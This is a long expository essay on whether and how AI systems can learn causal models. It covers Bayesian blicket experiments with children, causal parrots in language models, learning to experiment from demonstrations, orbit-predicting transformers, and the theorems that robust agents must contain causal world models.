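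Some systems cancel effects by design. A good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature in all weather, so records would show almost no correlation between indoor and outdoor temperatures. In other systems, causes can be detected only when they are considered together. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) discusses cases like a hallway light with two switches, where flipping either one changes the light. If each switch is up half the time at random, knowing the position of one doesn't help predict whether the light is on, although the two positions together determine it. The paper proposes a weaker assumption under which a method can detect such cases and recover part of the causal graph.

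Another way to weaken the assumption is to let the method return "undecidable" for some links. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) analyses one such assumption, k-triangle-faithfulness, and compares how often it and the stricter assumption fail. Accepting some undecided links seems worthwhile for anyone who has to act on the answer, since an undecided link is safer than an arrow that points the wrong way.

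Deb and colleagues, who test AI agents on finding causal graphs, discard any system in which a relevant correlation falls below 0.1. This makes the scoring fair, but it also means the agents are never tested on systems in which causal effects nearly cancel out.

### Prior knowledge in place of data

People often learn causes from far less data than these calculations suggest. *Bayes and blickets* (Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues) compares flipping a switch and seeing a light come on with taking a drug and losing a headache. One flip is nearly enough to convince us that the switch controls the light, because we expect a working switch to work every time and a light seldom comes on by itself just as we flip a switch. Headaches often go away without help, and drugs don't always work, so one recovery is weak evidence that the drug worked.

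Under Bayes' rule, a learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by how likely the data would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a light has a one in 10,000 chance of coming on by itself just as the switch is flipped, seeing it come on once multiplies the odds that the switch controls it by about 10,000. If a working drug would raise the chance of recovery from 40% to 60%, one recovery multiplies the odds that the drug works by only 1.5.

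Gopnik's team uses its light-up box to study this kind of learning. Researchers call the objects that set it off "blickets" and the box a blicket detector. Tenenbaum and Griffiths, in *Theory-Based Causal Inference*, assume that the learner knows that the box lights up if and only if at least one blicket is on it. With two blocks, there are then just four hypotheses. Suppose that each block has a 20% chance of being a blicket, independently of the other. The experimenter puts both blocks on the box, which lights up, and then puts the first block on alone, and it lights up again:

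| | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Chance that the second is a blicket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| After both together | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| After the first alone | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first trial rules out "neither". The other three hypotheses had a total probability of 0.36, so dividing by 0.36 gives the second row, and the second block's chance of being a blicket rises to 0.2/0.36, or 0.56. The next trial rules out "second only", so the first block must be a blicket. That fully explains why the box lit up earlier, so the second block's chance returns to 0.2. Standard methods for learning causal graphs could conclude almost nothing from two trials.

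### What children do

In one of the original experiments, described in *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations*, Gopnik and colleagues showed young children two objects. Object A lit the box by itself, B did not, and then the two together lit it twice. The children said A was a blicket and B was not. In another version, A lit the box three times by itself, while B failed once and then worked twice. This time the children said both were blickets. In each version, the box lit up on all three occasions when A was on it and on two of the three when B was. So the children were not just counting how often each object and the light went together.

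According to Griffiths and colleagues, Sobel and colleagues later gave 3- and 4-year-olds the problem in the table, except that the two blocks lit the box together twice before the first lit it alone. Children often said that the first block was a blicket and the second was not. When the first block instead failed to light the box alone, they said that the second was a blicket and the first was not.

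The researchers then changed the children's prior. Before the test, children saw 12 blocks tried on the box, and either 2 or 10 of them worked. Nearly all the children still said that the first test block was a blicket. Four-year-olds tended to say that the second block was a blicket if blickets had been common, and that it wasn't if they had been rare, as Bayes' rule predicts.

How well children infer causes depends partly on their age. According to *Investigating the development of causal inference by studying variability*, most 19-month-olds can tell that an object that only works alongside a known blicket is not a blicket itself, but some other inferences come later. Munro notes that the Bayesian account fitted 4-year-olds' answers but not 3-year-olds'. Sobel and Munro, cited by Griffiths and colleagues, found that children used the base rate correctly only if they understood how the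 box worked. Their success therefore seems to depend on specific knowledge as well as general reasoning ability.

Adults can give numerical ratings, which allows a stricter test. Griffiths and colleagues told 60 students that some pencils contained "super lead" and showed them how common these pencils were. The students' ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions of a Bayesian model that the researchers had not adjusted to fit them. In a second experiment, with 20 students, super pencils were rare. Pencils A and B together set off a super-lead detector, and then A and C did. Bayes' rule gives A an 88% chance of being a super pencil and B and C 27% each. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students gave A an average of 6.7 and the other two 3.4, so they ranked the pencils correctly but were less certain than the evidence allowed.

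People can judge causes even from a single event. In an experiment that Tenenbaum and Griffiths analyse, people watched a heavy block drop onto a long beam, and some time later a trap door at the end of the beam opened. They rated how likely it was that the block had jarred the door loose. Closer blocks usually seemed more likely causes, but this advantage disappeared and even reversed when the delay was long. Unlike a simple rule that causes are close to their effects, a model of vibrations explains this pattern, because a strong jolt nearby should have opened the door quickly if at all.

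### When the prior is wrong

Prior knowledge reduces the data a learner needs only if it is roughly correct. Suppose that 80% of blocks are blickets but the learner still believes 20% are. After the two trials in the table, it gives the second block a 20% chance of being a blicket, when the correct probability is 80%. Repeating the same trials a thousand times would not change this, because the first block already explains the results. Putting the second block on the box alone would show in one trial whether it is a blicket.

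A mistake about how the box works is harder to correct. Suppose the box needs two blickets together to light up, while the learner believes that one is enough but that the box fails 10% of the time when it should light. The learner tries each of two blocks alone and nothing happens, then tries them together and the box lights up. With a prior of 0.2 per block, it becomes about 99% sure that exactly one of them is a blicket and that the box failed to light when that block was tried alone. Further rounds with the same results make it even more confident in this wrong conclusion.

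A learner that initially gave the two-blicket rule a 5% probability would do much better. That probability would rise to 6% after the first round, 40% after the second and 87% after the third. If a learner starts by giving the true rule a probability of zero, Bayes' rule can never raise it.

Real people make a similar mistake. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik describes an experiment in which some participants saw evidence that single blocks worked the box and others saw evidence that it needed a combination. Both children and adults initially thought a combination less likely. They then saw a demonstration with new blocks that fitted either rule, and had to work the box with those blocks. Children and adults did equally well when the earlier evidence favoured single blocks, but children did substantially better when it favoured combinations. The researchers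 found the same pattern with low-income children and adults in Peru. The adults' stronger expectations, which normally let them learn from less data, seem to have hurt their performance here.

One remedy is to learn the rule and the blickets at the same time. *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* models a learner that holds beliefs about which blocks are blickets (s) and about what sort of rule the box follows (f). After placing a set of blocks q on the box and seeing the outcome o, it updates both:

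P(s, f | q, o) ∝ P(q, o | s, f) × P(s, f)

What a learner discovers about the rule carries over to the next box, even if all the blocks are new. People presumably acquired some of the prior knowledge that helps them learn so fast in this way, so they may appear to need little data partly because they collected some of it years earlier. An AI system would get this earlier experience from its training, and how much less data it then needed would depend on whether the new problem followed rules like those it had already encountered.

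## Can a system learn about causes from text and recordings alone?

Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, and many robots and game-playing programs start from recordings of others' actions. A system that learns this way never tries anything itself. By the causal hierarchy theorem, it could almost never work out what an action would do from observational data alone. Yet language models answer many causal questions correctly.

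### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) offers one explanation for why models that learn from text are right about some causes and wrong about others. It compares two ways of learning that air gets colder with altitude. A scientist can take readings at many heights and work out which variable affects the other, or anyone can read the Wikipedia article. Both give the same answer, but Zečević and colleagues think only the first deserves to be called understanding. Some texts are also wrong, so a model that learns from them will get some causes wrong.

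Their theory is that text offers a way around the hierarchy theorem. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth increases both. In a toy version, a country eats a lot of chocolate if fair coins 1 and 3 both land heads, and has many laureates if fair coins 2 and 3 both do, so coin 3 represents wealth. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate then have many laureates, compared with a quarter of all countries. Making a country eat more chocolate would leave its chance of many laureates at a quarter. Data on chocolate and prizes can't establish this without further assumptions, but encyclopedia text about them can, because it may describe the causal graph directly.

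Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if its training text contained the fact and repeating it reduced the training error. They call such models causal parrots. Proving this would require tracing the facts in the training data, which they admit is close to impossible, so they tested only how often models answered correctly.

GPT-3 correctly answered 9 of 20 questions about chains of causes (if A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?). GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly, though an earlier version of the test was already online and may have been in its training data. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about invented things called quabs, blaongs and wahrgs, which it couldn't have learned facts about from an encyclopedia. It may have learned the pattern of the argument from text, but then it was repeating a rule of inference,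 which is much more useful than a fact.

Familiar words help language models answer causal questions. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the meaningful variable names in three sets of causal questions with placeholders, leaving the graphs and probabilities unchanged. The accuracy of models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters fell by 7.6, 27.0 and 11.1 percentage points on the three sets. Part of what looks like causal reasoning in these fairly small models therefore depends on recognising the subject matter.

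A language model that only parrots causal facts from its training text can still give correct answers. Zečević and colleagues, who make the parrot charge, write that it doesn't matter where a model got a fact about interventions, as long as the fact is right. A model trained on the right books would be reliable about altitude and temperature, but it would be no use for a system nobody has written about.

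### Text reports experiments

The argument from the hierarchy theorem also assumes that everything a system reads is observational data. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that experimental results in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. The internet is full of reports of experiments, including informal ones such as a programmer's account of changing one setting after another until a bug went away.

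A model still has to give such reports the right weight when other evidence points the opposite way. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested this in 50 simulated worlds. In each one, raising X raises Y, but a hidden confounder makes high X go with low Y in the records. Xun trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to look at four records from a world and predict Y for various settings of X. Each row below is a separate model, which had the same kind of records in training and testing:

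| Records shown | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations, two experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four experiments | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Observations can't settle the direction of causation when there is a hidden confounder, so errors are expected from the model that saw only observations. The errors of the model with mixed records are more worrying, because it had two experiments on X and still got the direction backwards in 19 worlds. When Xun deleted the observations at test time, the same model was right in seven of nine worlds. It had learned to use experiments, but the observations interfered. These models had only about 26 million parameters. A version with 930 million made the same mistake at a similar rate, though it is still tiny by current standards.

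### Learning how to experiment

A system may also learn how to run its own experiments by reading about other people's. Lampinen and colleagues argue that this is possible if the system learns to experiment until it has found the causal structure, and then to use that structure to reach a goal. The experimenting can be a fixed routine, which is easy to copy. After completing it, the system has all the information it needs to choose well, even if the causal structure is new.

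The experiment used five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every episode. An agent had five turns to set a variable to 4 or −4 and see how the others changed. It then had to make one named variable as large as possible. The training data were recordings of an expert program that tried each variable once and then took the best action. The agent learned only by copying the expert's choices and never acted during training.

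In all 1,277 graph structures used for training, D had no effect on E, even indirectly, but in the test it was the strongest influence on E. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward, whereas an agent that had merely memorised which variables matter would have ignored D. It also chose the best action more often than four simpler rules, such as repeating the experiment that had given the highest value or relying on correlations.

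The agent did need to experiment when tested. Lampinen and colleagues trained and tested another version that only watched the variables change by themselves, and it did much worse. The agent also handled new graph structures less well after training on 428 structures instead of 1,277, and it handled them badly after training on 195.

Explanations helped in a harder game, where an agent earned a reward for picking the odd one out by colour, shape or texture and had to find out which feature determined the reward. In one version, the rewarded object in the recordings was always unique in all three ways, so the recordings could not show which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when each feature singled out a different object, because the explanations supplied causal information that the recordings lacked.

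Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features earned the reward. Chinchilla could run the experiments and identify the third feature as the right one, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It did much worse on texture when the experiments in the examples ended as soon as they revealed the answer, because the examples then never included a test of texture.

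This is good evidence against the view that passive training can teach only correlations. But the graphs were small, and the agent could see every variable and set any of them without penalty. The recordings also came from an expert that experimented thoroughly. Passive training gave the agent a method for learning causes, but the agent still needed new experiments to learn the causes in each new graph. Someone planning an action that can't be rehearsed may be unable to run such experiments.

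### Joining causes into chains

A model that has learned many separate causal facts may still lack a causal model that connects them. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (ICLR 2026) examines this using invented worlds, each with a known causal graph and variables that are true or false according to logical rules. The researchers trained language models on text describing events in these worlds, then tested them on simple predictions, questions about associations and questions about interventions. Because the models could not have read about these worlds elsewhere, they had to rely on what they learned from this text.

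The models learned individual mechanisms, and they handled changed conditions if their training included a few examples of those conditions. But they struggled to join mechanisms into new causal chains, to handle scenarios with a new structure, and to apply what they had learned from one kind of task to another. For example, a model might learn from some texts that opening a valve fills a tank, and from others that a full tank sets off an alarm, but fail to predict that opening the valve will set off the alarm. The study concludes that current models learn local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the whole.

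In 2023, GPT-4 could follow chains of up to nine links when the question included every link. The difficulty may therefore be combining facts that a model learned at different times. A model that reasons at length before answering might be able to recall the links one by one and then join them, which is closer to the task GPT-4 could already do.

Models can also be trained specifically to join causal links. Xun, Vashishtha and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on demonstrations of causal rules, including the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The transformers then applied the rules to more complex graphs than those in the demonstrations. So the ICLR result probably reflects what the models were trained on as well as what such networks can learn.

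### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler could predict a planet's position because he knew that orbits are ellipses. Newton's law of gravity explained why they are ellipses, and it also applied to problems that Kepler's rules did not cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them.

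They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a list of positions over time for up to ten planets. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it a little further to predict forces, which under Newton's law follow

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Given 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

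Next, Vafa and colleagues trained the model on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. For each of five samples, they had a program search for the formula that best described the model's predictions. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The model could not have worked out the force from a planet's path alone, because the path reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. But the researchers had also given it two force readings from every test system, after which only the distance should have mattered. A very simple method recovered Newton's law all five times when it was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

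Similarly, models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello chose a legal next move more than 99% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The model had retained only enough information about the board to predict the next move.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three general-purpose models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in five orbits, with ten force values for each orbit, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. Their training data certainly covered Newton's law, so they apparently failed to recognise that it applied. This was a small test of models from the first half of 2025, and it provides little evidence about those of late 2026.

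Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit model. It divided each axis into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, so it had only a rough idea of distance. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions in training so that the model would learn to recover from small errors. They also varied how many past positions the model could see. They then checked how well a simple linear formula could read the force, or the dimensions of the ellipse, from the network's internal activity (1 would be perfect):

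| Past positions visible | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. The ellipse-fitting version made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the two by prediction error would have picked the wrong one for learning about causes. If a rocket pushed the planet off course, an ellipse fitted to its earlier path would be useless, but the force law would still hold.

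Recordings of orbits can therefore be enough to learn about forces. However, Liu and colleagues knew to limit the model to two positions because they already knew Newton's law. Their simulated sun also always had the same mass. The same limit would not have worked in the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, where the mass varied, because two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its sun pulls on it. Finding the force inside a network also doesn't show that the network can use it for a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

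### Copying a driver

A system that learns by copying people can mistake an effect of their actions for a cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) call this causal confusion and illustrate it with a car. Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, because a driver who is braking in one frame was usually already braking a moment earlier. The network may learn to brake when the light is on. When driving by itself, it would then fail to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the network brakes.

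If the dashboard is hidden, the network has to learn from the road and drives better. Its score on the recordings would not have revealed that the extra information made it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues propose letting the system act in its environment, or consult an expert, to find out which cues matter. A little driving would quickly reveal that a network braked only when the brake light was already on.

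The opposite problem arises when recordings leave out something the expert knew. Lampinen's agents avoided it because their expert based its actions on experimental results that the agents could also see.

### Learning from video

Video offers far more recorded experience than any set of expert demonstrations, but ordinary video has no record of the actions taken. Researchers also disagree about whether video generators such as OpenAI's Sora are world models, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues note in *World Models* (2026).

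Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented in 2025, learned the effects of actions from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. It needed the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only a small part of the video. Dreamer 4 then practised inside its own world model, and collected diamonds in the real game without having played it during training. Reaching a diamond takes more than 20,000 actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. Minecraft recordings suit this method well because every keystroke is an intervention in the game, and the screen shows most of what the player knew when choosing it.

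Another approach is to make a video model identify causes before it predicts. In *CausalWM*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 31,000 hours of data to write out the relevant variables step by step and then generate the video. The model ranked first on the TriWorldBench leaderboard and did well at predicting the results of given actions. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the causal steps are correct or simply help the model produce better video.

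*Multiverse Mechanica* (Ness, Cannizzaro and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test. It examines whether models trained on video games learn the rules of play or only reproduce how a game looks, and it treats learning a rule as the ability to answer counterfactual questions. For example, a model might see a fighter take a blow and have to show the same blow landing on a fighter with a shield. However convincing the shield looks, the model passes only if the damage changes and everything unrelated to the shield stays the same. Games suit such tests because a game engine can replay a moment with one thing changed and produce the correct answer.

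## Must a capable agent have a causal model?

Gaps in an AI system's causal knowledge would matter less if it could act well without a causal model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and reacting, with no internal model of the world. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a controller that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy this theorem, although people often cite it as proof that a good controller must have a model of what it controls.

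Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps its regret (its shortfall from the best policy) low across a large enough range of changed conditions.

The allowed changes are called local interventions. Each one replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone. It might fix the value, add a constant to it, or turn every yes into a no. Interventions can also be mixed, so that one happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Hiding some of the agent's information is allowed too. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no practice under the new conditions. An agent that had to discover the change would need at least as much knowledge.

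A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition. To control a result despite disturbances, an agent must know how the direct causes of that result affect it, what affects those causes, and so on.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

The hospital example from earlier illustrates the proof. Suppose an observer knows what the drug does to each kind of patient but not how many patients are resistant. An AI doctor always picks the best policy, but it cannot see who has hypertension, so it can only treat everybody or nobody. If a share p of patients is resistant, treating everybody saves a share p of all patients, and treating nobody saves 0.3 + 0.4p. Treating everybody is better when p is above one half.

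The observer now describes a series of altered hospitals to the AI doctor. In each, a fraction q of the patients are as before and the rest have been made resistant. If r is the original share with resistance, the new share is qr + (1 − q). The AI doctor treats everybody when q is small and nobody when q is large, and it switches where the new share equals one half. Calling that point q*, the observer can work out that

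r = 1 − 0.5/q*

An AI doctor that switches at q* = 2/3 has revealed that 25% of patients are resistant.

The same method can find the direction of an arrow. The observer repeats the series, but with hypertension removed from all the unaltered patients. Resistance causes hypertension in this hospital, so removing hypertension leaves resistance at 25% and the switch stays at 0.667. In a second hospital with identical records, hypertension might instead cause resistance. Removing hypertension there would cut resistance to 1.6%, the rate among patients without hypertension, and move the switch to 0.508. At q = 0.6, the right policy is to treat everybody in the first hospital and nobody in the second. An observer could not distinguish the two hospitals from any number of records, even if they included resistance, yet an agent that does well under every change needs a different policy in each.

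Richens and Everitt's general proof starts with the variables that directly affect the result and works back through their causes. It covers almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the conditions. The exceptions depend on a coincidence, such as a variable that changes the spread of the results but never their average.

Real agents make mistakes, so the switching point is less precise. If the AI doctor can lose up to one percentage point of survival, it may switch anywhere between 0.644 and 0.689, and the observer can only tell that resistance is between 22.4% and 27.4%. With two points of regret, the range is 19.6% to 29.7%. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to regret. With 15 points of regret, the AI doctor could treat everybody in every mixture and never switch. In larger graphs, regret can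 cause the method to miss weak causal links, but the links it does report are real.

They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret. An agent's choices across all these changes therefore contain the same information as a causal model. This doesn't show that the agent thinks using such a model. A table listing the best choice for every possible change would contain the same information, even if nothing in the machine resembled a causal graph.

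The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the other variables that affect the result. This assumption fits a diagnosis better than a military campaign, where every move changes the situation. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

### Agents that pursue long goals

Richens and colleagues study how an agent handles new goals in a world whose rules stay the same. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between sequences. If the agent's failure rate is δ, its chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

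The proof again uses choices between two options. Suppose the observer wants to know how often pushing a stiff door opens it. The agent must press a left or a right button and then push the door 100 times. It succeeds if it pressed left and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed right and the door opens more than k times. If the door opens on 30% of pushes, a good agent presses right when k is well below 30 and left when k is well above it. The value of k at which the agent switches buttons, divided by 100, gives an estimate of the probability that a push opens the door.

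For an agent that can handle goals of up to n steps, the error in each estimated probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, where P = 0.3, this gives:

| Longest goal | Largest error, 10% failure rate | Largest error, 90% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 101 steps | 0.068 | 0.205 |
| 1,001 steps | 0.022 | 0.065 |
| 10,001 steps | 0.007 | 0.020 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But the bound on the model's error is much looser for rare events, relative to how often they happen. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, an agent with a 10% failure rate on 101-step goals could have an estimate of that probability that is off by 0.0047, nearly five times the true value. An agent can therefore be good at ordinary goals and know almost nothing about rare disasters.

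The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices place no useful limit on the probabilities of the outcomes. The agent only has to know which action is more likely to work. It would choose a lever that works 90% of the time over one that works 20% of the time, and would make the same choice if the figures were 51% and 50%. An agent with longer-term goals also has to know how likely each action is to work.

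The theorem's guarantee holds only if the agent is competent at every goal in the set, and no real agent is. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents trained on random exploration of a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to any of them. The models recovered from these agents were still accurate on average. Their accuracy improved with the length of the goals the agents could handle, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

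A perfect model of these transitions can still leave some causes undetermined. Suppose a clinic records each patient's blood pressure and headache every evening. A model might predict tomorrow's readings exactly, given today's readings and any of the clinic's existing treatments, without determining whether high blood pressure causes headaches within the day or headaches raise blood pressure. The difference would matter only when someone invented a pill that acts on blood pressure alone, because the pill would relieve headaches only if high blood pressure caused them. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed conditions takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

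### Chance, hidden facts and single tasks

Both theorems originally required agents that never choose at random, and the 2025 one also required a fully visible world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chooses a button by coin toss gets at least half of the best possible success rate, even though its choices reveal nothing.

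Cifuentes also extends the result to worlds that the agent sees only partly or not at all. This works because the goals in the proof are about the true state of the world, and an agent with unlimited time can complete the pushes by wandering at random, so it needs knowledge only for the opening bet. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, it would not have to know about the hidden states. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking a long time might also invalidate the result. The extension is therefore hard to apply to a commander, who sees only part of the battlefield and is usually short of time.

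Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, handles hidden facts in a more natural way, by asking which future observations an agent must be able to predict. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Let w be its chance of making the worse bet and m the distance of the event's probability from one half. The share of the best possible success rate that it loses is then

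w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the event has an 80% chance, an agent that loses 3% bets wrongly 4% of the time. If the event has a 51% chance, the agent can bet wrongly 76% of the time for the same loss. An agent must therefore get the clear cases right to perform well, but it can often get close ones wrong. An observer can also learn from simple bets only whether an event is more likely than not. To recover its probability, the observer has to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning.

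Nayebi's result also shows when an agent needs a memory. Two histories may end in the same observation but justify opposite bets, each with high confidence. For example, an empty road may be safe if it has been empty all week, but dangerous if a column of tanks has just left it for the woods. An agent that does well in both cases must remember enough to tell them apart. The result assumes only good average performance, but its conclusion covers only what the tasks test. As with the perfect drug trial, knowing what each action leads to does not settle most counterfactuals.

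Competence at one task requires very little knowledge of the world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much an optimal policy for a single reward reveals about a world with n states and m actions. If all worlds are equally likely beforehand and the policy uses no memory or randomness, it reveals exactly n log₂ m bits. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of such a world takes 1,900 probabilities. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) addresses the case between one task and all tasks. It proves that an agent competent across a distribution of tasks has a partial world model whose worst error is bounded. So Brooks could be right about a machine that does one task, but he is probably wrong about one that has to handle almost any task.

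### What failure reveals

These theorems assume an already competent agent, so they don't show that any method of training will produce one. Richens and Everitt note that training across many environments rewards an agent for learning a causal model, but the agent still cannot learn one that its training data do not identify. So an agent with only the hospital's records, and no experiments or prior knowledge, could not be sure of doing well under every change, however intelligent it was.

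The theorems also don't specify how much training data is needed. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) concludes that learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensors with few interventions is "practically intractable". In its experiments, a model without a causal graph performed as well in unfamiliar conditions as one with a graph when both had complete observations, but the correct graph helped when part of the world was hidden. An explicit graph may be most useful when information is scarce, although a system without one can sometimes learn the same things.

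Checking that an agent meets the conditions of the 2024 theorem is also impractical. A yes-or-no variable can be left alone, flipped or fixed at either value, so ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ combinations of changes, more than a million, not counting mixtures. Passing a few dozen tests is evidence of some causal knowledge, but an agent could also pass them because its training included similar conditions.

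Extracting the model could also take a lot of testing. Even in a world with 20 states and 5 actions, testing every transition with 100 repetitions takes about 200,000 goals, and the number grows with the square of the number of states. Richens and colleagues leave more efficient methods to future work. Even if an agent contained a model of something as complicated as a real economy or army, its owners would not yet have a practical way to read it.

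Failure under changed conditions is informative, but it has several possible explanations. Suppose a salty new diet gives every patient in the hospital hypertension. An AI doctor that keeps treating everyone with hypertension will now treat every patient, and 25% will survive, whereas 40% would survive if it treated nobody. If nobody told it about the diet, it may not have noticed the change. If it did know, it may wrongly believe that hypertension makes patients resistant. Or it may have the right causal model and plan badly, a possibility that Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Asking the AI doctor to predict survival under each policy would help separate the last two explanations, since a bad planner with a good model should still predict that only 25% would survive if it treated everybody.

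An AI cannot be broadly competent without causal modelling, which is the important point for McCluskey's suggestion. To plan well for many kinds of war, under conditions it had never met, an AI would need a good deal of causal knowledge about war. Richens and colleagues say an agent that cannot feasibly learn such a model beforehand will have to learn while it acts, no faster than it sees the results of its actions. In a war, that would mean learning from battles it was already fighting.

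## What do written tests of causal reasoning show?

Nobody can watch an AI system choose under every change of conditions that the theorems require, so most researchers ask it questions in writing instead. Their tests differ in how much they tell the system beforehand:

| The test supplies | The system has to work out |
|---|---|
| A short everyday story | What caused an event, or what would have happened without it |
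| A causal graph with probabilities | What the records would show, or what an action would do |
| A list of correlations | Which causal claims follow from them |
| Rules linking invented events | What would have happened if one event had been different |
| A story and a data file | How large an effect is, or that the data cannot reveal it |

The everyday tests are now too easy for the best models. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, report that advanced models do very well on CRASS, where a typical question states one premise and asks what would have happened without it. They warn that real cases often involve long accounts, several interacting events and unobserved factors. They also describe a 2025 evaluation by Yu and colleagues, in which scores dropped sharply when models had to judge how strongly each of several events had contributed to an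 outcome. Everyday questions are also open to the causal parrots charge because a model may have read the answer, a problem that formal questions are meant to avoid by making the model calculate.

### A formal question and its answer

CLadder, released in 2023, is one of the most widely used formal tests. A program picks a causal graph, assigns probabilities, computes the right answer and writes the question in English. The original set has 10,112 yes-or-no questions about seeing, doing and imagining. *CRAWDAD* (2025) illustrates these three levels with students who drink coffee before an exam. The question below is in the same style, with invented numbers.

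Half of all students are tired. Tiredness makes students more likely to drink coffee and less likely to pass, and coffee also affects whether they pass. Coffee drinkers make up 80% of the tired students and 20% of the rested ones. These are the pass rates:

| | With coffee | Without coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Tired | 50% | 40% |
| Rested | 90% | 80% |

Would more students pass if everyone had to drink coffee than if nobody could?

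In the records, 80% of coffee drinkers are tired, so 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of them pass. Only 20% of the others are tired, and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80% = 72% of them pass. But if everyone had to drink coffee, tiredness would no longer influence who drank it, and half of the drinkers would be tired:

P(pass | do(coffee)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

P(pass | do(no coffee)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%

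So the answer is yes, even though coffee drinkers do worse in the records. We can also use the same table to answer a question about imagining: how many of the coffee drinkers would have passed without coffee? The result is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%, compared with the 58% who did pass.

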